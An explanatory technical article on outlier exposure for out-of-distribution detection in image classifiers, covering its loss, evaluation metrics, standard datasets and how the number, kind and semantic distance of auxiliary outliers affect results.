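# How the Number, Kind and Semantic Distance of Auxiliary Outliers Affect Outlier Exposure

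## What outlier exposure is and how its results are measured

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a machine-learning model to recognise inputs that lie outside its task. Besides its ordinary training data, the model receives an auxiliary collection of examples that belong to none of its classes, and the training penalises confident answers on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced and named the method. Training on one collection of outliers is intended to lower the model's confidence on other kinds of outlier that were not in its training data.

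In-distribution (ID) data belong to the classes that the model is meant to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data belong to none of them. A good detector flags OOD data. Auxiliary outliers are extra examples used in training, which researchers try to keep separate from the OOD data used for testing. The choice of auxiliary outliers affects how well the detector works a good deal.

### Why a classifier can be confident about the unknown

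A classifier with k classes outputs k numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so a classifier of handwritten digits cannot assign any probability to "not a digit". It could still spread its probability evenly over the ten digits, but it seldom does because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the tenth class gets a probability of 69%. If the tenth logit is 5, the probability is 94%.

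Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier's average confidence was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect this problem in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top logit and the rest grows linearly with the multiplier, and the top probability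 tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical linear weights in that region.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot be scaled up forever. The noise experiment suggests that the problem arises even without such extreme scaling. They also point out that rescaling the softmax after training does not fix it. They instead trained for low confidence on noise images, a method similar to OE that they developed at about the same time.

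Even when a classifier's confidence is inflated, it can help separate familiar inputs from outliers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, which is far too high for images that belong to none of its classes. Yet a random CIFAR-10 image had a higher top probability than a random scene about 95% of the time. The top probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and its negative serves as an outlier score, so a lower MSP means a higher score. An operator picks a threshold, and the classifier gives no answer for any input whose score exceeds it, so a person or another system can take over.

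### The training objective

OE tries to widen the gap between the MSP of known and unknown inputs. Write f(x) for the vector of k probabilities that the classifier gives to input x, and f_y(x) for the probability of the correct class y. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

E_ID[ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E_aux[ H(U; f(x′)) ]

where E_ID is an average over labelled ID data, E_aux is an average over auxiliary outliers x′, and U is the uniform distribution that gives every class a probability of 1/k. The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy loss of classification. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction:

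H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) · [ log f_1(x′) + … + log f_k(x′) ]

Suppose a classifier with ten classes sees an auxiliary photograph of a teapot. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine classes 0.01, the loss, using natural logarithms, is (0.094 + 9 × 4.605) / 10, or about 4.15. If it gives every class 0.10 instead, the loss is log 10, or about 2.30, the lowest possible value. The vision experiments use a weight λ of 0.5, so the two predictions add about 2.08 and 1.15 to the objective.

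The loss never reaches zero, but this doesn't affect learning, which depends on the loss's slope. For each logit, the slope equals the predicted probability minus 1/k. In the confident case, the slope is 0.81 for the "cat" logit and −0.09 for each of the other nine, so a training step lowers the "cat" logit and raises the others. In the even case, every slope is zero. Many later papers write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which equals this loss minus log k and has the same slope.

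For a labelled photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.09 for the confident prediction and 2.30 for the even one, the reverse of the order for an outlier. A cat overlooked in the auxiliary set therefore trains the network to contradict its labelled examples.

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a classifier normally and then fine-tuned it with the combined objective, for ten epochs in most of the vision experiments. They set λ using validation outliers, such as uniform noise, averages of two training images and images cut into shuffled patches, and chose a value that barely affected classification accuracy. For text they used λ = 1.0. They did not tune anything on the test outliers.

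### Metrics, and a trap in comparing them

A detector's accuracy depends on the threshold the operator chooses, so papers report measures that either cover all thresholds or use one set by a rule. To see how these measures work, suppose a classifier gives four ID images MSPs of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and three outliers MSPs of 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ID image. The four ID images and three outliers here form 12 pairs. The outliers at 0.45 and 0.30 get higher outlier scores than all four ID images, and the one at 0.92 gets a higher score than two of them, so the detector orders 10 of the 12 pairs correctly and the AUROC is 83.3%. Random guessing would average 50%.

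AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. When the list is read from the most suspicious image down, the precision at each successive outlier is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5. Averaging these values, a common way of computing the area, gives 86.7%. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of outliers in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues test with one outlier to every five ID images, so chance in their experiments is about 17%, and an AUPR of 58% is well above chance.

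FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. With only three outliers, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the detector must flag everything with an MSP of 0.92 or less. That includes two of the four ID images, so the FPR95 is 50%.

So far, outliers have been the positive class, as in the 2018 paper. Many later papers treat ID data as positive instead. FPR95 is then the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. In the toy case, it must accept everything that scores 0.60 or higher, which includes one of the three outliers.

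| Metric on the same seven scores | Outliers positive | ID data positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AUPR | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| FPR95 | 50.0% | 33.3% |

AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel noted, because reversing both the labels and the scores leaves every pair in the same order. The other two metrics change. FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images rejected when 95% of outliers are caught if outliers are the positive class, and the share of outliers accepted when 95% of in-distribution images are kept if in-distribution images are.

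Readers cannot tell from the label "FPR95" alone which version a paper uses. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the original OE paper for its metrics but defines FPR95 differently, with ID data as the positive class. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition as *AOE* and reports 13.76% for plain OE on CIFAR-10, against 9.5% in the 2018 paper. The higher figure does not show that OE got worse, because the definition, auxiliary set and test sets all differ. An FPR95 figure is best compared only with others from the same study.

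### Two test settings

Most of the figures so far come from multi-class OOD detection, in which a classifier must tell several known classes apart and also detect inputs that belong to none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that many current comparisons follow, defines the task this way and reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes.

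One-versus-rest anomaly detection is a different problem built from the same images. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Researchers treat one class of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane", as normal and train a model only on images of that class and auxiliary outliers. At test time, the other nine classes are the anomalies. Researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one and average the AUROC.

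With a single normal class there are no class probabilities to flatten, so the MSP score and the uniform target do not apply. OE instead trains a model to separate normal images from auxiliary ones, using either an ordinary two-class classifier or a one-class method that gathers normal images around a point and pushes the outliers away from it. Liznerski and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier reached a mean AUROC of 96.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for the best method that used neither outliers nor a pre-trained network.

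Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat one-class detection as an extreme case of open-set recognition. Open-set recognition trains on K of a dataset's N classes and tests on all N, and one-class detection sets K = 1. Work on OOD detection more often takes its test outliers from another dataset. They also warn that these fields use different names for similar ideas. For example, "background modeling" and some "semi-supervised anomaly detection" closely resemble OE.

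The setting matters when judging an auxiliary set, because a number of outliers that is enough for a detector trained only on airplanes may be too few for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The airplane detector has to separate one compact group of images from all others, while the classifier has to separate a hundred groups that are scattered among the other images.

### The standard datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the usual ID datasets. Each has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, divided into ten classes in CIFAR-10 and a hundred in CIFAR-100. The two share no classes, but some are similar, such as "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100. Researchers often use one dataset as test outliers for the other. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit, and serves as ID data in some experiments and OOD data in others.

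For larger images, Hendrycks and colleagues drew their auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the images of ImageNet-1K. They paired these outliers with Tiny ImageNet (200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene).

For SVHN and the CIFAR datasets, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 images scraped from the web. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from this collection (*Automating Ambiguity*, 2022), so they first removed the images that appear in CIFAR.

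Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited that collection in *Large image datasets* (2020) and found slurs among its category labels and offensive pictures under them. Its creators withdrew it within days of press enquiries. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they blamed automatic collection from a list of nouns, said that 80 million such small images were too many to check by hand, and asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

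Much CIFAR work instead uses a subset called 300K Random Images, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer as a cleaned alternative in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper. They removed images with divisive metadata, images of CIFAR classes, and images of the classes in Places and LSUN, two scene datasets that often supply test outliers. The filter in the paper removed the CIFAR photographs themselves but left other photographs of cats and trucks in the collection. The repository's stricter filter is meant to remove those too.

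### The original results and OE today

The 2018 experiments compared the plain MSP detector with the same classifier after OE fine-tuning. Each number below is an average over ten runs and eight or nine test sets, with outliers as the positive class.

| ID dataset | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, with OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
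| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector set to catch 95% of outliers would have wrongly rejected about 35% of in-distribution images before OE and fewer than 10% after it. Classification error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start gave a lower error (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%), but it took more time and sometimes more memory.

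The averages slightly overstate OE's benefit on photographs, because three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 consist of synthetic noise or blobs. On those three, OE cut the mean FPR95 from 50% to 14%. On the other five, which contain photographs, the mean fell from 70% to 53%. With CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. Replacing MSP with a score based on the whole distribution of probabilities lowered the average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 38.5% to 33.3% without retraining. The paper also made early observations about the auxiliary data, including that a small part of the collection was enough, that noise was a poor substitute for photographs, and that closeness to the ID data could matter.

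OE's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K at 224 × 224 pixels, according to the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*. Shen and colleagues have since used it there as a baseline, and it had an FPR95 of 61.9%, compared with 75.2% for MSP, counting ID data as positive. Some of that gain may come from the fine-tuning itself, since classification accuracy also rose, from 68.7% to 75.9%. Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers, had an FPR95 of 49.5%.

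In 2026, researchers use plain OE mainly as a baseline and modify either the loss or the outliers, for instance by blending the outliers with ID images. Wan and colleagues replace the uniform target with a softened copy of the model's own prediction. Shen and colleagues separate ID data from outliers in the network's internal features, which reduces FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 13.76% to 4.36%.

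## How to compare auxiliary sets fairly

To compare auxiliary sets fairly, an experimenter trains the same model in the same way on each set, so that any difference in the results comes from the outliers. They fix the network, the number of training steps, the number of outliers in each batch and the weight λ, and change one property of the outliers at a time. They test each trained model on several OOD sets, some near the training classes and some far from them, and report ID accuracy beside the detection scores. They also repeat every run with different random seeds, which change the network's starting weights and the order of the data.

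### Fixing the training

The training recipe can matter more than the outliers. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300K Random Images as outliers and used the top logit as the score. The mean AUROC over six test sets was 98.6% with their own recipe but 88.0% with OE's official settings, although the official settings gave slightly higher ID accuracy (94.8% against 94.2%). Replacing the outliers with YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr images, while keeping their own recipe lowered the AUROC by only one point, to 97.6%. Anyone who compared outlier sets across the two recipes would mistake a training effect of about ten points for an effect of the outliers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies the effect of training strategy alone, using ImageNet models not optimised for OOD detection.

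A fair comparison also uses either the same weight λ for every auxiliary set or the same search for λ over the same validation outliers. If an experimenter tunes λ for one set but not another, the comparison partly measures the difference in tuning. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) varied λ on CIFAR-10 in *The Best of Both Worlds*. FPR95, with ID data as the positive class, was 35.2% without OE, 8.4% with λ at 0.0005 and 5.6% with λ at 0.5. Across the same three settings, classification error on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 9.6% to 13.6% and then to 18.5%.

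*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) has a simple design that others could copy. It trains two networks on CIFAR-100, each once without outliers and once with each of three outlier sets, and keeps Tiny ImageNet out of training as an independent test.

### Why the number of images never changes alone

Suppose training lasts S steps with B outliers in each batch, and the auxiliary set holds N images. Each image then appears r times on average, where

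N × r = S × B

If S and B are fixed, a smaller N always means a larger r. A smaller random sample may also cover fewer classes.

For example, suppose an auxiliary set has 600 classes with 500 images each. Training runs for 100 epochs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 128 labelled images and 256 outliers per batch. Over the resulting 39,100 steps, outliers appear about 10 million times. The table shows the average result of reducing the auxiliary set at random.

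| Images kept | Classes covered | Appearances of each image |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 600 | 33 |
| 3,000 | 596 | 3,300 |
| 300 | 236 | 33,000 |
| 30 | 29 | 330,000 |

If detection gets worse from the top row to the bottom, the cause could be fewer images, fewer classes or more repetition. Cutting the set from 300,000 images to 3,000 barely changes the number of classes, but each image is repeated a hundred times as often. Cutting it from 3,000 to 300 increases repetition further and also removes more than half of the classes.

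To test the effect of diversity, an experimenter can fix the auxiliary set at 3,000 images and draw either five from each of 600 classes or 500 from each of six. Images then repeat equally often during training in both cases. The experimenter should redraw the six classes several times, because the result could vary greatly with how closely they resemble the training classes.

To test the effect of the number of images, the experimenter can keep all 600 classes and draw 5, 50 or 500 images from each. If the number of training steps is fixed, the model sees each image more often when the set is smaller. Training on the smaller sets for fewer steps would keep this repetition constant, but then the amount of training would differ. The experimenter can check whether repetition matters by saving the model at several points during training and comparing detection at each point. If detection peaks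 early and then declines with the small set but keeps improving with the large set, repetition probably explains part of the gap.

### Choosing test sets and repeating runs

Auxiliary outliers should share no classes with the test outliers, or the model can learn to recognise the test classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the classes of its training, validation and test outliers separate, whereas the benchmark's first version let training and test classes overlap. Its auxiliary set for CIFAR experiments, TIN-597, consists of the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, which is one of the test sets, minus 203 that are related to CIFAR classes. The validation outliers are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that are not used in testing. In time series, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the same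 principle by training on near outliers when the test outliers are far, and on far outliers when they are near.

A comparison needs both near and far tests because OE can improve results on one and worsen them on the other. On ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses the other 800 classes as auxiliary outliers. Compared with plain MSP, OE raised the near AUROC from 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered the far AUROC from 90.1% to 89.0%.

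Even an average over far sets can hide large effects. Wang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100, again with the top logit as the score, show this well:

| Test set | AUROC without OE | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.2% | 94.3% |
| Textures | 79.3% | 88.4% |
| Places365 | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| LSUN, cropped | 77.8% | 72.5% |
| LSUN, resized | 81.6% | 73.2% |
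| Mean | 79.8% | 79.6% |

OE gained nine points on house numbers and on textures, and lost between five and nine on three sets of scenes, but the mean barely changed. A different choice of test sets would have made the same model look much better or much worse.

The number of runs needed depends on the test. Over three runs of OE on CIFAR-100, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports a standard deviation of 0.10 points for near AUROC and 1.49 for far AUROC. If two auxiliary sets each had that spread over three runs, the 95% confidence interval for their difference would exclude zero only if the difference was above about 0.2 points on the near tests or 3.4 on the far ones. Many differences between auxiliary sets are smaller than 3.4 points. When the auxiliary set is a small sample, each run should also draw a new sample, because otherwise the spread leaves out the variation from sampling.

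### Measuring semantic distance

An experimenter who wants to vary how near the outliers are needs a way to measure nearness. One option is a taxonomy such as WordNet, a database that links each noun to the more general noun above it, so that "tabby" leads to "cat" and eventually to "animal". The distance between two classes is the number of links between them. *OpenOOD v1.5* used WordNet to find the 203 classes to remove from TIN-597. But a classifier works from appearance, and classes that are close in a taxonomy may not look alike. In a taxonomy of animals, a dolphin is closer to a bat than to a shark, but in a photograph it looks more like a shark.

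Labels such as "near" and "far" can also make comparisons misleading. In the original *OpenOOD* (2022), near test sets differ from the ID data only in content, while far sets also have an obviously different style. SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in both respects, so comparing SVHN with CIFAR-100 cannot show which difference matters. For ImageNet-1K, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that sorting a thousand classes by meaning was hard, and instead calls a test set near if detectors did badly on it. Under that definition, concluding that near outliers are hard to detect is circular.

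A better comparison varies content within a single source. The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Wang and colleagues use, does this with CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. It assigns some species to training and divides the rest into easy and hard groups by how closely their visual attributes match those of the training species. Without OE, AUROC was 88.3% on the easy birds and 79.3% on the hard ones. Every image comes from the same collection, so style is unlikely to explain the gap.

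Another measure uses a network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes for an image before the final classification. The experimenter averages the features of each set and takes the distance between the two averages. These averages can match even when the sets differ. If half of the outliers have a value of −10 on some feature and the other half have +10, their average is 0, the same as for ID images that all have 0.

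The measured distance also depends on the layer used. Wang and colleagues compared activations at four depths of a ResNet-18. New classes from CIFAR-10 looked like the training classes in the early layers and differed only in later ones. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, differed sharply in the early layers but became more similar in later ones. A distance from early layers would therefore mostly capture style, and would rank SVHN as far and the new CIFAR-10 classes as near.

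Distances measured in later layers can also mislead, because a classifier learns only what helps it separate its own classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs, barely above chance. Dogs would hardly count as outliers by this network's features, so a network with broader training is a safer choice for measuring distance.

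Text embeddings compare classes without using images. A language model turns each class name into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. Li and colleagues did this with the language model BERT, for a classifier with the classes "keyboard" and "porcupine" and an extra outlier class trained on cups and skyscrapers. With the extra class, the classifier detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Ambiguous class names can distort the measure. In CIFAR-100 a mouse is an animal, but the word "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" because it also means a computer accessory. Text embeddings also don't capture style, so two sets with the same class names get a distance of zero even if one contains photographs and the other drawings.

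Since these measures fail in different ways, a result is more convincing if it holds under at least two of them.

### Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers

Wang and colleagues attribute much of OE's success on standard benchmarks to overlap between the auxiliary and test outliers in feature space. The two sets can overlap even if they share no classes, because images from different classes can be very similar.

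They measured overlap in two ways. In the simpler one, they scale every feature vector to length 1, find the K auxiliary images closest to each test outlier, and average the distances:

distance = (1 / (K · n)) · Σᵢ Σₖ d(zᵢ, zₖ)

Here n is the number of test outliers, zᵢ is the feature vector of test outlier i, and zₖ is that of its k-th nearest auxiliary image. The other measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions, so it can detect differences that a comparison of the two sets' averages would miss. It adds the average similarity within the test set to that within the auxiliary set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets.

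On both measures, AUROC fell as the distance grew. Wang and colleagues plot values of about 91% to 95% for small images and about 60% to 80% for large ones. They also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual test images in the combined ID and auxiliary data. For Textures and Places365, the neighbours came from the auxiliary set, but in the large-scale tests they did not consistently come from it.

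OE did worse in those large-scale tests, which used a ResNet-50 and covered new ImageNet classes and new kinds of bird, car and aircraft. Over the eight tests with new classes, the scores average 84.1% without OE, 81.0% with scenes from Places as outliers and 74.2% with YFCC-15M. The paper gives the YFCC-15M average as 71.1%, which does not match the eight scores it reports. Places helped a little on the new ImageNet classes, raising AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easy ones.

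The evidence that overlap explains OE's success is weaker than it looks, because test sets close to the auxiliary set may also be easier for other reasons, such as lying far from the ID data. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) applies OE with corrupted CIFAR-10 images as outliers and tests on the same corruption at a different severity, so the test data closely resemble the training outliers. Mean AUROC was 0.98 on severe corruptions but 0.89 on mild ones, and the worst mild case scored 0.65. The mild images were presumably harder because they looked more like clean ones.

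A cleaner test keeps the test sets fixed and changes only the outliers, as Wang and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. In their plots, 300K Random Images overlaps more with the test sets than YFCC-15M does. Mean AUROC was 94.4% without OE, 97.6% with YFCC-15M and 98.6% with 300K Random Images, so YFCC-15M still gave three quarters of the gain despite overlapping less. The remaining difference came mainly from iSUN and the resized LSUN images. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out resized LSUN because its images contain artefacts that make detection trivial. Without iSUN and resized LSUN, YFCC-15M would score higher than 300K Random Images, at 99.1% to 98.6%.

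The near tests fit the overlap explanation better. When six CIFAR-10 classes were known and the other four were new, AUROC was 92.5% without OE, 96.3% with 300K Random Images and 90.4% with YFCC-15M. But other causes are possible. The 300K Random Images set comes from the same collection as CIFAR, so the two share a style, and the 15 million everyday photographs in YFCC-15M probably include some of the training classes.

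The *OpenOOD v1.5* results, which predate the study, show that the benefit of OE does not depend on shared classes. With TIN-597 as outliers, OE raised near AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.3% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100. The benefit may still depend on shared style, since TIN-597 and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between distance and performance when they applied OE to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They suggest this is because CLIP had already learned from YFCC-15M, and pushing those images away damaged its features.

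An evaluation should include some test sets from a different source than the auxiliary images, and should plot AUROC against distance rather than report only an average. Auxiliary sets should be cut to the same size before their nearest-neighbour distances are measured, because adding images to a set can reduce this distance but never increase it.

### The cost on shifted images of known classes

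A detector can also improve by giving low confidence to too many inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, using three seeds. The outliers came from TIN-597, which, despite its name, contains none of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. OE improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST. The researchers think this is because handwritten digits differ so much from natural photographs.

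They then tested classification on images of the known classes that looked different from the training images, a change known as covariate shift. Two test sets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, contain images of the same kinds of object from other sources. The third, CIFAR-10-C, applies 15 corruptions such as blur, fog and noise to CIFAR-10. OE lowered accuracy by more than ten points across these sets.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback with random noise. In the table, "before" means ordinary training and "after" means training with OE. ImageNet-RC is a shrunken version of ImageNet-1K, and ImageNet-800 consists of the 800 classes outside ImageNet-200.

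| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on noisy images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.11%, 96.04% | 87.35%, 72.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 96.11%, 95.94% | 87.35%, 80.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.99%, 80.21% | 55.95%, 45.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.99%, 80.15% | 55.95%, 46.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 85.15%, 84.92% | 74.84%, 74.75% |

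Clean accuracy, the figure that most papers report, hardly changes in any row. Accuracy on noisy images can depend a good deal on the choice of outliers. On CIFAR-10, it falls by 15 points with ImageNet-RC and by 7 with TIN-597. Yet ImageNet-RC gives better detection, with 6.6% of outliers accepted against 11.6% for TIN-597. On ImageNet-200, accuracy on noisy images barely falls, but detection also improves much less, with the share of accepted outliers dropping only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

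Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the conflict. They prove that

loss on shifted images ≥ C − √2 · E[(L − log k)^½] − 2d

where C is a constant, L is the OE loss on test outliers and k is the number of classes. The quantity d measures how differently networks of the given type can behave on shifted images and on new classes. As predictions on outliers become uniform, L approaches log k, the middle term vanishes and the minimum loss on shifted images rises. If the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, d is large and the bound has little force. The theorem concerns cross-entropy rather than accuracy, and a classifier can become less confident without changing its top answer. The measured drops in accuracy are therefore the stronger evidence.

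Whether a model should classify a shifted image depends on the application. *OpenOOD v1.5* holds that a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some artefacts make predictions so unreliable that the system should reject the image. Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy, which allows for both. It counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier names the right class, and a rejected OOD image as correct if the classifier would have got it wrong. In their large-scale tests, with the top logit as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over thresholds was 0.658 without OE and 0.611 with YFCC-15M as outliers.

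A comparison of auxiliary sets should therefore include at least one set of shifted ID images, and the experimenter should decide before testing which shifts the model ought to handle. MNIST results should also be reported separately, because *OpenOOD v1.5* averages them with results on SVHN, Textures and Places365, and gains on those three can hide a failure on MNIST. *One Model, Many Behaviors* puts MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in a separate "extreme" group.

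## What one image to a few hundred outliers can achieve

When only one class is normal, a detector can work well with very few outliers. Liznerski and colleagues trained one-versus-rest detectors, doubling the number of random outliers from one until the set was so large that no outlier appeared twice in training. On ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier outperformed the best earlier method with about 256 random outliers. The researchers also searched for the most and least useful single images to use as the whole auxiliary set. A good choice gave a mean AUROC of almost 80%, while a bad one made the detector worse than guessing.

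### The two detectors

Both detectors pass an image x through a network that outputs a vector φ(x), and then turn the vector into a probability l that the image is normal. Both minimise the same cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a normal image and y = 0 for an auxiliary outlier, each image adds

−y · log l(φ(x)) − (1 − y) · log(1 − l(φ(x)))

The detectors differ only in how they compute l. The binary classifier, or BCE (for binary cross-entropy), takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Its boundary is a flat surface in the feature space, and everything on one side counts as normal, however far it lies from the normal training images.

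Hypersphere classification (HSC) uses the distance from a fixed centre instead. In its simplest form, l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²), where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector z and the centre is at zero. The loss then becomes

y · ‖φ(x)‖² − (1 − y) · log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

A normal image adds its squared distance from the centre to the training loss, so training pulls normal images inwards. An outlier adds 2.35 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.46 at 1 and only 0.05 at 3, so training pushes outliers away strongly when they are close and hardly at all when they are far. The region that counts as normal is a ball, and an image's outlier score is based on its distance from the centre. Without outliers, only the inward pull remains, and the method becomes an older one, Deep SVDD.

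In their experiments, Liznerski and colleagues replaced the squared distance with √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points. This raised mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points. *AP-OOD* (2026), a detector for text, uses a loss of the original form. It takes exp(−d²) as the probability that an input is in-distribution, where d is a distance it learns.

A long-standing view in anomaly detection is that a ball around the normal data works better than a flat boundary. A handful of outliers will probably lie on one side of the normal data, so a flat boundary may leave the other sides open, while a ball encloses the data. On this view, HSC should easily outperform a classifier with a flat boundary when outliers are scarce.

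### From one outlier to the whole set

For CIFAR-10, Liznerski and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers and took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet-30, they used a larger residual network and took outliers from ImageNet-22K without the ImageNet-1K classes. Every batch held 128 normal images and 128 outliers. When the auxiliary set had fewer than 128 images, the batch contained repeats.

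A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images and training lasted 200 epochs, so the network processed about a million outliers however many distinct ones were in the set. With a single outlier, it processed about a million versions of one photograph, each with random cropping, flipping, colour changes and noise. The experiment therefore shows what a few distinct images can do when repeated many times, but provides little evidence about short training. Even with the full outlier collection, removing these random changes lowered HSC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 by more than four points.

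HSC led when outliers were scarce, but the classifier soon overtook it as their number grew. The table gives the approximate number of outliers at which this happened and the mean AUROC for the full sets. On CUB, one bird species is normal at a time.

| Normal data | Classifier overtakes HSC at | HSC, all outliers | Classifier, all outliers | Best result with no outliers or pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
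| CIFAR-10 | 8 outliers | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet-30 | 32 outliers | 97.3% | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| CUB | 32 outliers | 83.2% | 84.1% | 59.0% |

With the full sets, the two methods score within a point of each other on all three datasets, so someone with a few hundred suitable photographs can use a standard classifier. The main reason to prefer HSC is having only a few dozen photographs or fewer.

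On ImageNet-30, the classifier's performance rises steeply with the first few hundred outliers. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) reported in an earlier version of *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* that 64 random outliers took the classifier past 85.7%, the best published result they knew of. By the later version, a method without outliers had reached 91.6%, and the classifier needed about 256 outliers to pass it. The number rose because the classifier had a higher score to beat. On CIFAR-10, Ruff and colleagues found that 128 outliers made the classifier competitive with the best methods that used none, which then stood at 90.1%.

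Random guessing gives 50% and the full collection gives 97.7%, so the first 256 outliers account for at least 42 of the 48 points available on ImageNet-30. The last six points would still matter to an operator who needs few false alarms. At 91.6%, the detector puts 8.4% of pairs of normal and anomalous images in the wrong order, compared with only 2.3% at 97.7%.

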